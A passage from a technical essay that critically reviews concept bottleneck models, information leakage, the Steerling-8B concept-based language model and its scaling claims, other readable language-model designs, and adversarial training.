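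Another of their experiments used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was positive when at least two were true. They left the third concept out of the bottleneck. The other two determine the answer if both are true or both are false, but if only one is true, the answer is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.875 if each value represents only its own concept. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third.

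Two obvious remedies failed. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to represent the missing concept, but the named units still carried information about other concepts. Removing the correlations between concepts did not work either, since uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. In both cases, an auditor could not use the predictor's weights to tell how much each concept mattered.

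Rounding each concept to yes or no before it reaches the predictor removes the decimals. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with deliberately uninformative concepts was highly accurate with unrounded values, and rounding cut its accuracy to about 50%. Rounding strictly limits how much information each concept can carry, but a long list of concepts can still carry a lot. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts revealed more about the digits than one might expect.

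### Penalising extra information

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing more. In principle, one unit could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

The minimal CBM adds a penalty for anything in a unit's value that the concept label does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to the squared distance between the encoder's output and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two striped birds of different species have the same target, so if their values differ, at least one is penalized. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.81 differ by only 0.06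 in log-odds, so with that much noise even the best guess about which one the encoder started from would be right about 51% of the time.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about unlisted attributes that the bottleneck removes, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a minimal CBM under the strongest penalty they tried.

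| Dataset | Leakage: CBM | Leakage: minimal CBM | Accuracy: CBM | Accuracy: minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (shapes of simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shapes of simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (the bird photographs) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animal photographs) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

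In the first two datasets, the model has to name an object's shape, but the listed concepts contain little information about shape. An ordinary CBM was still almost always right, so most of its accuracy came from information outside the concepts. A user who read its concept scores as the reasons for its answers would have been badly misled. The minimal CBM's 24.9% accuracy is roughly what the concepts alone can support.

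The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on the three sets of photographs but removed only part of the leakage, and hardly any on CIFAR-10. Because a penalty discourages leakage without preventing it, an auditor still has to measure what remains. That is hard outside an experiment, because the measurement needs labels for the attributes that the concept list omits. Almudévar and colleagues suggest substitute measures computed from the listed concepts alone.

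### Buying the accuracy back

Other researchers have instead let more information through the bottleneck. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces the concept embedding model (CEM), which replaces each concept's single number with a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. If the probability is 0.1, the predictor receives 10% of the "present" vector plus 90% of the "absent" vector. A user who knows that the concept is present can set the probability to 1, so that the predictor receives only the "present" vector. The training program makes such corrections at random so that the predictor learns to respond to them.

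Both vectors depend on the image, however, so a correction swaps one image-dependent vector for another. This prevents the abrupt failure in the striped-wing example, because confirming a concept no longer erases the other information its value carried. But the predictor can also receive different vectors for two birds with identical concept lists, so the concept list does not determine the answer. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues measured 43.2% leakage in a CEM, more than the 35.0% in an ordinary network with no concepts.

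He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-CBM*, compared several designs on the bird photographs.

| Design | What the predictor receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | A yes or no for each concept | 70.8% |
| Standard CBM | A score for each concept | 75.2% |
| CEM | A vector for each concept | 79.9% |
| Chat-CBM | The names of the concepts found, and a shortlist of species | 81.5% |
| Ordinary network | No concept layer | 82.5% |

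For the first three designs, accuracy rises with the amount of information that gets through the bottleneck. Chat-CBM instead gains accuracy from a more complicated predictor, a large language model that reads the names of the concepts and chooses from a shortlist of species. Users can correct it in ordinary sentences and mention features that aren't on the concept list, such as a forward-arching feather on the head. But the predictor is a black box that can combine concepts in any way. Some leakage may also remain, because the shortlist comes from a standard CBM's scores.

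A hybrid CBM explicitly adds a residual channel, a set of unnamed units that pass information around the concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that a user can't cleanly correct one concept in such a model, because the unnamed units may carry information about the same concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that the right training solves this problem. The method adds a penalty for wrong answers when all the listed concepts have their true values, which trains the predictor to use corrected concepts while still letting the unnamed units supply information missing from the list.

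In the main test, the bird models had only 22 concepts. A hybrid with 500 unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a CBM trained independently to limit leakage. The hybrid's accuracy rose when users supplied true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two leakage-limited models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 matched.

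Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no real concept list is complete. The argument is strong if users want accurate answers and corrections that work, but much weaker for an auditor who wants to rule something out. The hybrid is nearly 26 percentage points more accurate than the leakage-limited model, and its 500 unnamed units are the likeliest source of the difference. Matching the five largest weights does not show what the other units do together. If one of them responded to a watermark or a person's ethnicity, the concept list would not show it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but treats them as a general problem with neural networks and does not try to address it.

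Almudévar and colleagues, by contrast, do not count the accuracy their penalty removes as a loss, because the concepts never justified it. The disagreement is partly about what a bottleneck is for. A doctor may reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but a regulator who needs to know that a decision rests only on permitted factors would have to accept lower accuracy or ask for a longer list of concepts.

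### Captions as the bottleneck

A caption can mention features that nobody thought to list. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes three to five descriptions of each image, and a program replaces any species or category name with a phrase such as "the object". A separate text classifier then predicts the class from the descriptions alone.

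The classifier identified 76.9% of the birds and 73.9% of the images in ImageNet. The best concept models that use image features reached 86.7% and 83.7%, although the comparison is rough because the underlying networks differ. On a set of flower photographs, the gap was 15 points, which suggests that some differences between flowers are hard to put into words or that the captions left them out.

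Everything that reaches the classifier is text that a person can read, which closes the residual channel. Wording can still carry hidden information as easily as a decimal can, although Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage by construction. If the captions used "slender" for one species and "slim" for another, the classifier could learn the difference without a reader noticing. The caption writer was not trained on the classification task, so its training did not reward such a code. But training did not reward one in the experiment with fours and fives either, and the encoder still leaked information. The classifier is also a transformer, so it has no fixed limit on how many words can interact.

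The researchers tested corrections on images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. Adding one typical phrase for the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. This confirms that the text drives the answer, but the researchers had to know the right class to choose the phrase, so the gain does not predict what a user without that knowledge would achieve.

### Finding concepts first and naming them later

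*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts without a list of concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a pool of thousands. Most tasks need only a small part of this pool, and the AnyBottle method selects that part by comparison with an unrestricted "teacher" model.

Each round begins with the images on which the small model differs most from the teacher. The program finds the regions that influenced the teacher but not the small model, lists the features active there, and adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. In one run, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the small model recognize chainsaws better. After the last round, the program trains a predictor that works with any number of features, added in the order they were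 found, so it can stop early on easy images. The predictor needed two features to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 features on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. On five of the six, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer features than a weighted sum over the whole pool. On a set of news articles, about 94 features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as with 31,477 features. Skin lesions were harder, and the model needed 135 features to reach 90% of its final accuracy.

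This helps auditors, because a person can check 145 features but not 31,477. The names are less reliable than in Koh's design, where people define a concept and the encoder learns to match it. Here, an automated system proposes a name for a feature that already exists. Stammer and colleagues have not yet verified these names and recommend that people check them. They also point out that the method reproduces the teacher's behaviour, including any shortcuts, though a short list should make shortcuts easier to notice.

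### Who chooses and labels the concepts?

Labelling images for 100 concepts takes about 100 times as much work as labelling them for one, so researchers have tested concept bottleneck models on a narrow range of data. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers and found that 72 used the same set of bird photographs.

Many developers now ask a language model to suggest the concepts and a vision-language model to label images with them. The suggestions can include facts that no photograph shows, such as where a species breeds. A score for such a concept has to come from something else in the image, so it is misleading. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues used an expert's list of concepts and automated only the labelling. The labels could still differ considerably from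 human ones, and the bottleneck models often gave correct answers based on poor concepts. High accuracy on the task is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect on corrections using artificial images of robots, where they knew the rule that determined each robot's type. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of CBMs before and after the researchers replaced uncertain concept values with the true ones.

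| Source of the concepts | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule, labelled correctly | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts listed from a sample of robots, labelled correctly | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by a vision-language model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the right concepts, a CBM and a well-informed user together beat the ordinary network. The second list failed because it included the six foot shapes in the sample but left out the distinction that mattered, which was whether a foot was pointed or flat. When a robot had a new foot shape, the correct answer for every foot concept was "no", so the user couldn't supply the missing fact by correcting the concepts.

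In the last two rows, true information lowered the models' accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own concept values to yes or no. Rounding corrected no errors, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had relied on the decimals, as in the striped-wing example.

Automating the corrections also caused problems. A language model and a simulated expert each judged about 80% of the robots' features correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the feature that most often needed correcting. A checker's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much its corrections will help if it makes errors on the same features as the model it checks.

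A small amount of expert labelling may be enough to improve the concepts. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) used expert labels for as little as 1% of the images, and a statistical model to extend those labels to images that a vision-language model represents as similar. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those from the vision-language model alone. This reduces how much experts have to label, but someone still has to decide which concepts belong on the list.

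That decision is easiest when the task itself supplies a complete list of concepts. A completed Sudoku board is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once, so 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, are always enough. Skirzyński and colleagues let models pass uncertain boards to a person but required 99% accuracy on the rest. A standard CBM handled 80% of the boards itself, and an ordinary network handled 3%. The validity rule combines all 27 concepts, but a weighted sum with a cut-off can represent it, as with the hidden rule of ten conditions.

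Small errors also add up over a long checklist. If each of the 27 detectors is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model will reject 24% of valid boards. When blurrier images made each detector a few points less accurate, the share of boards the CBM could keep fell from 80% to 59%. Errors add up in the same way when a language model answers a fixed list of questions about an AI agent's next action and the agent may proceed only if every answer is satisfactory.

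## Can a language model be built to be readable?

A bird classifier only has to tell 200 species apart, and a list of 112 attributes covers many of the differences. A language model has to predict the next piece of any text, so its concepts would have to cover law, cookery, computer code and everything else people write about. The company Guide Labs has built Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 named concepts and about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe its design and report that making it interpretable had little downside. They work for Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it offers the model through a product called Clarity.

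Most language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Steerling instead fills in blocks of 64 hidden tokens, a method known as masked diffusion. In training, a program hides random tokens in a text and the model learns to restore them. One advantage is that hidden tokens can represent missing information in a form the model already knows. To measure how much a word in the prompt mattered, Madsen and colleagues compare it with a hidden token, where others would use an artificial blank. But their formula also averages over blends of the word and the hidden token, and these blends never occur in training.

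### Splitting the hidden state

For each token position, the network computes a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the token and its context. An ordinary language model passes this list, h, straight to its output layer, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each of about 100,000 possible tokens. The token with the highest score is the most likely one. Steerling first splits h into three parts and adds them up again:

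h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

Each named concept has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers and an activation between 0 and 1. The known part, k̂, is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part, û, is computed the same way from another 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of any token y is an exact sum of contributions. With W_y for the token's weights and a dot for the weighted sum:

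score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first two terms split into one contribution per concept. Suppose the model is scoring the word "dose". If the concept "medicine" has an activation of 0.8 and would add 2.5 points at full activation, it contributes 2.0. If the unknown concepts add 1.5 and the residual adds 0.5, the total is 4.0. A user who sets "medicine" to zero and changes nothing else can predict that the score will fall to 2.0. The split is exact for scores but not for probabilities, because a token's probability also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

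Steerling's scores therefore have interaction order 1 in its concepts. As in other concept bottlenecks, though, the words that determine the concept activations can interact without limit. In "not a good film", the network has to combine "not" with "good" before it sets those activations. A list of concept contributions might include "criticism", but it would not show how the two words produced it.

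### What the residual does to the restriction

Substituting the definition of ε into the first formula gives h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h. As long as the model keeps the residual ε, the output layer receives the original hidden state, so the concept module changes none of the scores. Madsen and colleagues note this identity in an appendix.

Anyone could split the hidden state of an ordinary language model in the same way. Suppose someone picks a random vector, names it "honesty" and gives it an activation of 1. The residual would subtract the same vector, so the scores would stay the same and the contributions would still add up exactly. Exact sums are therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts to compute its scores. This also means that a user who changes an activation has to hold the residual fixed, because recalculating it would cancel the change.

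The restriction has to come from training, which combines four losses. The main one penalises wrong predictions of hidden tokens, as in any model of this type. The concept loss compares the activations with labels. Each label covers a whole passage, so the program computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once there. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three hidden tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

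The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what remains of the hidden state after the correct known concepts are subtracted, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, to keep the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It detects only linear correlation, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed that uncorrelated values can still leak information about each other. During pretraining, the main phase of training, these two losses adjusted only the part of the network that computes the unknown concepts.

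Two further measures push the model to use its concepts. Training randomly drops out the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't rely on it completely. Training also replaces the predicted known part with one built from the correct labels, always at the start and half the time later in pretraining. When Madsen and colleagues phased out this replacement completely in a smaller model, the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 when they kept using it half the time.

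In Rudin and colleagues' formula, all of these count as penalties rather than constraints, so the model can still send information through the residual.

### Naming 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built one with a pipeline called Atlas. A language model from the company Mistral read 44 million short passages and gave each one about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "missing dog". This produced some 14 million different tags. A program grouped them into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the rest, and a further step merged near-duplicates. Guide Labs also added short lists of labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to alignment. A smaller model then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages of training data.

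The labels are rough. The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 on a scale where 2 means that a concept is only weakly present in a passage and 3 means that it is moderately present. The same Mistral model that wrote the tags and named the clusters also produced these ratings, and it later rated Steerling's concepts. If it consistently misapplies a term, the error won't show up in its ratings. People who rated small samples of the earlier tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is somewhat reassuring.

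Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for decoys.

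This is good evidence that the names fit the words, but it does not show that the corresponding activation in Steerling means what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is possible. For example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender.

### How much of a prediction passes through named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues call their main measure concept contribution. For each predicted token, they add the absolute sizes of the contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual, then calculate the share that comes from concepts. Steerling's average share was 87.6% after its main training phases.

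That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not report the split. The share from named concepts could in principle be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 88%. The model has three unnamed concepts for every named one, and for each token it can use up to 128 unnamed concepts but only 32 named ones. Someone can study an unnamed concept and name it afterwards, but the design was supposed to make such post-hoc explanations unnecessary.

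Measuring contributions by absolute size can also make concepts look more important than they are. Suppose the named concepts add 10 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 10, and the residual adds 2. The final score of 2 comes entirely from the residual, yet the concept contribution is 20/22, or 91%. This extreme case is unlikely, because training sometimes drops the residual and the model would then fail. But the average would not reveal milder cancellation or a few predictions that depend mostly on the residual, so an auditor looking for a rare hidden rule would have to check the residual case by case.

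To measure concept alignment, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and had the Mistral model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most tokens match, with minor noise, and 3 means that there are also significant off-topic tokens. The test covers only a concept's effect on the output, not when the concept becomes active.

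The concept loss should fill that gap, since it compares activations with labels on new text, but Steerling's reported loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model recognises concepts well. The loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test of the labelling model, passages received about eight concepts each. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 1 in 4,000, would have a loss of about 0.0023, close to Steerling's.

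A user can also steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its hidden states. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts and gave each text two scores, each from 0 to 2, for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
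| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training that included steering, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced worse text. After pretraining, steering had no effect at any strength on about a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones. Training with steering improved the results, but the combined score was still slightly below that of a simple prompt on the earlier model.

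### What did Steerling give up?

Madsen and colleagues measured the effect of a strict bottleneck by removing the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The concept contribution rose to 100% because nothing else was left. But accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. It also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

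Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual in Steerling. They don't mention removing it for the benchmark tests, so the published scores almost certainly come from a model whose output layer receives the full hidden state.

Six months earlier, the company had described a stricter design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described models that left out the residual and passed only the known and unknown parts to the output layer. It reported that these models almost matched ordinary ones on five benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the later result. The difference may come from a change that saves parameters by confining all of Steerling's unknown concepts to a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Without a residual, everything outside that subspace has to pass through the named concepts.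 If the earlier models had no such limit, their unknown part could have replaced almost the whole hidden state.

The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. The compute estimates come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report on the company's website. Instruction tuning is the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

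| Model | Training compute compared with Steerling | Average on seven tests before instruction tuning | Average on six tests after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5× | 60.4 | Not tested |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

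Before instruction tuning, the six other models averaged 57.8, so Steerling was about 11% behind, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. Guide Labs also says Steerling beats models trained with comparable compute. That is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, the most similar model because it also uses masked diffusion. LLaDA scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute. After instruction tuning, Steerling was 26% below the average of the other models.

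Some of this is due to two pretraining mistakes that had nothing to do with the concept module. Madsen and colleagues report that they hid too many tokens late in the run and included too little mathematics and code. Further training repaired part of the damage. These differences in training make the benchmark table a poor measure of how much interpretability lowers performance. A fair test would need an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data and schedule, and Guide Labs did not train one.

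The module also adds parameters. It accounts for about 89% of the total when attached to a network of 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling, because the rest of the network grows faster with width than the module does. This assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, but Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million would need 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as the whole of Steerling, unless the developers found a way to compress the vectors.

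### Is the cost a small fixed offset?

To measure the drop in performance more carefully, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. They trained each family at four compute budgets, using four to six model sizes per budget. For each family, they estimated the lowest possible loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts new text) at each budget and fitted a line through the four results on logarithmic scales.

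They conclude that the module shifts the fitted exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset". Guide Labs says more simply on its website that the interpretable models have the same slope as ordinary ones, with a small gap in loss that stays constant as models get larger. The two claims are not equivalent, and the fitted numbers do not support the simpler one.

| Family | Exponent of loss (90% interval) | Loss floor (90% interval) |
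|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The exponent is the slope of the line. With ten times as much compute, the loss of the next-token models falls by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. Because loss falls faster with concepts, the gap shrinks as compute grows, and if the lines continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

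Madsen and colleagues give a good reason not to believe that the concept module's performance penalty shrinks with scale. Every model has the same list of concepts, and in the smallest models the concept module is larger than the rest of the network. These small models do unusually badly for their size, which makes the scaling line steeper than it would be for larger models. This bias makes the penalty appear to shrink as models grow.

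The loss floor is the loss that a model family would approach with unlimited parameters and data. The intervals for the fitted floors are wide and overlap within each pair, so we can't tell from them whether the module raises the floor, lowers it or has no effect. The fitted floors are lower with concepts, but it is also hard to believe that the restriction improves the best achievable predictions, since an ordinary model can compute everything that a model with concepts and a residual can.

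The experiments also cover a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1,000) that Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for the models with concepts, a factor of 31. The two ranges overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times the largest budget listed for an ordinary model.

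Steerling itself provides a partial check. Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict that its loss would be 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which means that Steerling gave the correct token about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than they had predicted. That is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation. It shows that developers can predict a large concept model's loss from small ones, but not how an ordinary model would have done with the same compute.

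The concept module could still plausibly cause little loss of capability, but that would be less impressive because, with the residual in place, the network doesn't have to give up any interactions. The module mostly gives the network an additional task, which is to label its own hidden states while it learns to predict text. The only test that removed the other route to the output found a large loss of capability.

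Madsen and colleagues also report that all four of their interpretability measures improve with compute. This was true across the small models, although compute alone explained only 50% to 75% of the variation in each measure. The measures did not always improve during Steerling's training. The overlap between known and unknown concepts, measured by the independence loss, rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. Further training reduced it, but instruction tuning then nearly doubled it, from 1.55 to 2.86.

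### Other ways to build a readable language model

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that make a model readable from the start. Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the result. Steerling meets this criterion despite its residual. They treat designs with side channels like this residual as a compromise that gives up some fidelity to gain capability.

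Of the designs in the survey, additive models restrict interactions the most, but they can't handle complex language tasks. Other designs divide a network into many small experts and send each input to only a few of them, or give each part of the computation a simple mathematical form. According to Gao and colleagues, developers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. They usually measure properties such as sparsity, which do not guarantee that a person can understand the model.

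Backpack language models, introduced in 2023, give each word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, one for each sense. One vector for "bank" might raise the scores of "loan" and "account", and another might raise those of "river" and "water". The output is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words in the text, and the weights can't be negative. In Gao and colleagues' formula, only this sum reaches the output, so the limit is stricter than Steerling's. If someone edits the vector for the financial sense of "bank", the change applies wherever the model uses that sense.

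The weights, however, come from a network that can combine all the words freely, so a reader can see that the financial sense dominated, but not why. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed vectors may be too simple where meanings interact. Because the model cannot construct a new meaning from "hot" and "dog", it can predict "mustard" after "hot dog" only if some word in the text already has a sense related to food.

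Prototype models use examples instead of senses. Madsen and colleagues describe one called PRISM, which builds each prediction from a weighted combination of a few prototypes. Each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training examples, so a user can look up the texts behind a prediction. Tracing an output to training data this way is about 500 times faster than with standard methods that estimate the influence of each example. Steerling also retrieves similar training passages, but with a separate search, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output. They note that Backpack models and PRISM are much smaller than Steerling.

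Another design restricts the information that a hidden state can carry. Codebook models replace each hidden state with a combination of a few entries from a learned list. Because the entries are fixed, there is less room for extra information in the decimals, which is where the concept bottleneck carried it in the striped-wing example. The entries have no names, so someone has to work out what they mean after training. Here, too, Gao and colleagues report that the evidence comes from fairly small models and few tasks.

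In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, which limit the connections inside the network. In an ordinary network, each unit receives signals from most units in the layer before it. The researchers forced most of these connections to zero throughout training, so that each unit had only a few inputs. They could then trace a small circuit of units that carried out a particular task. Of the designs discussed here, this one reveals the most about how a network combines its inputs, a process that Steerling and Backpack models leave hidden.

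Giving each unit only a few connections produces a sparse diagram that a person can follow from one step to the next. It does not guarantee a low interaction order, because stacked layers can still combine many features. Gao and colleagues report that the design reduces capability, runs inefficiently on current hardware and is hard to scale, but they do not quantify the loss of capability.

To get around this, the OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned mappings between their hidden states. People can then use the sparse model's readable features to interpret the more capable ordinary model. But the ordinary model still makes the decisions, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies again.

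### Concepts as a design choice

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that it is worth designing concepts in advance, even though researchers can look for them in a finished model. The main evidence is that only some of the features that sparse autoencoders find in a network's hidden states reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Shani concludes that such features belong largely to individual models, and that nothing in the architecture makes them stable or lets them combine systematically.

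Shani classifies the options by where the concepts come from and where developers introduce them. Developers can take concepts from the model's own representations or from human sources such as knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between things. They can introduce these concepts in the training objective, in the architecture, while the model generates text, or after training. Changing the objective is relatively easy but leaves the network opaque. Building concepts into the architecture lets people access and edit them directly, but requires more invasive changes. Shani finds relatively little work on using concepts during generation, when a model could operate on ideas instead of choosing one token after another.

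Madsen and colleagues make a similar argument for Steerling. The list of named concepts stays the same in every training run, so explanations of two versions of the model would at least share a vocabulary. That is an advantage over features that researchers have to rediscover each time. However, the 101,196 unknown concepts could differ from one run to the next, and even a named concept could acquire a different hidden meaning. Shani suggests adapting the stability test to designed concepts by retraining a model from different starting points and checking whether its concepts persist. Guide Labs trained only one model at full scale, so it has no such comparison for Steerling.

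Shani also warns that naming concepts does not make them combine according to reusable rules. In Steerling, for example, concepts can only add to or subtract from a score, so any rule that combines two of them has to operate earlier, in the part of the network that nobody can read. The additive last step makes each concept's contribution easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other.

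Someone also has to decide whose concepts to use. About 38% of Steerling's concepts are about science, which reflects the training texts, and only about 8 of the 33,732 labels relate to alignment. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the concepts describe what a passage is about. That is a serious limitation for an auditor worried about deception, because a truthful answer about a drug and a misleading one could both rely on "medicine" and "dosage", and their lists of named concepts might look the same.

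## Does training for robustness simplify interactions?

Steerling and the other designs above change how a model is built. Developers can also keep an ordinary network and change only its training, as they do with dropout. Adversarial training is the most studied method of this kind. Networks trained this way resist some attacks and look more readable in some tests. Several researchers have tried to explain both effects with simpler interactions or less overlap between the features the networks represent.

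### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause by changing each example within a set limit:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the correct answer, θ stands for the network's weights and δ is the attacker's change. ε limits the size of δ, and is usually small enough that people don't notice the change. A common limit for photographs lets each colour value change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

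Finding the exact maximum loss is rarely practical for a large network, so the training program approximates it. It calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, makes that change, trims the result back to the limit and repeats. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. With ten rounds of attack per image, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

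### What robustness costs in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a robust classifier may have to be less accurate on unaltered inputs, however much data it has. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1. One strong clue matches it 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak clues, which each lean towards it by only 0.03 on average, with random variation of about 1. Their average varies by only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can reverse the lean by shifting every weak clue 0.06 towards the wrong answer, and the classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time.

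A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The theorem implies that, in this example, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

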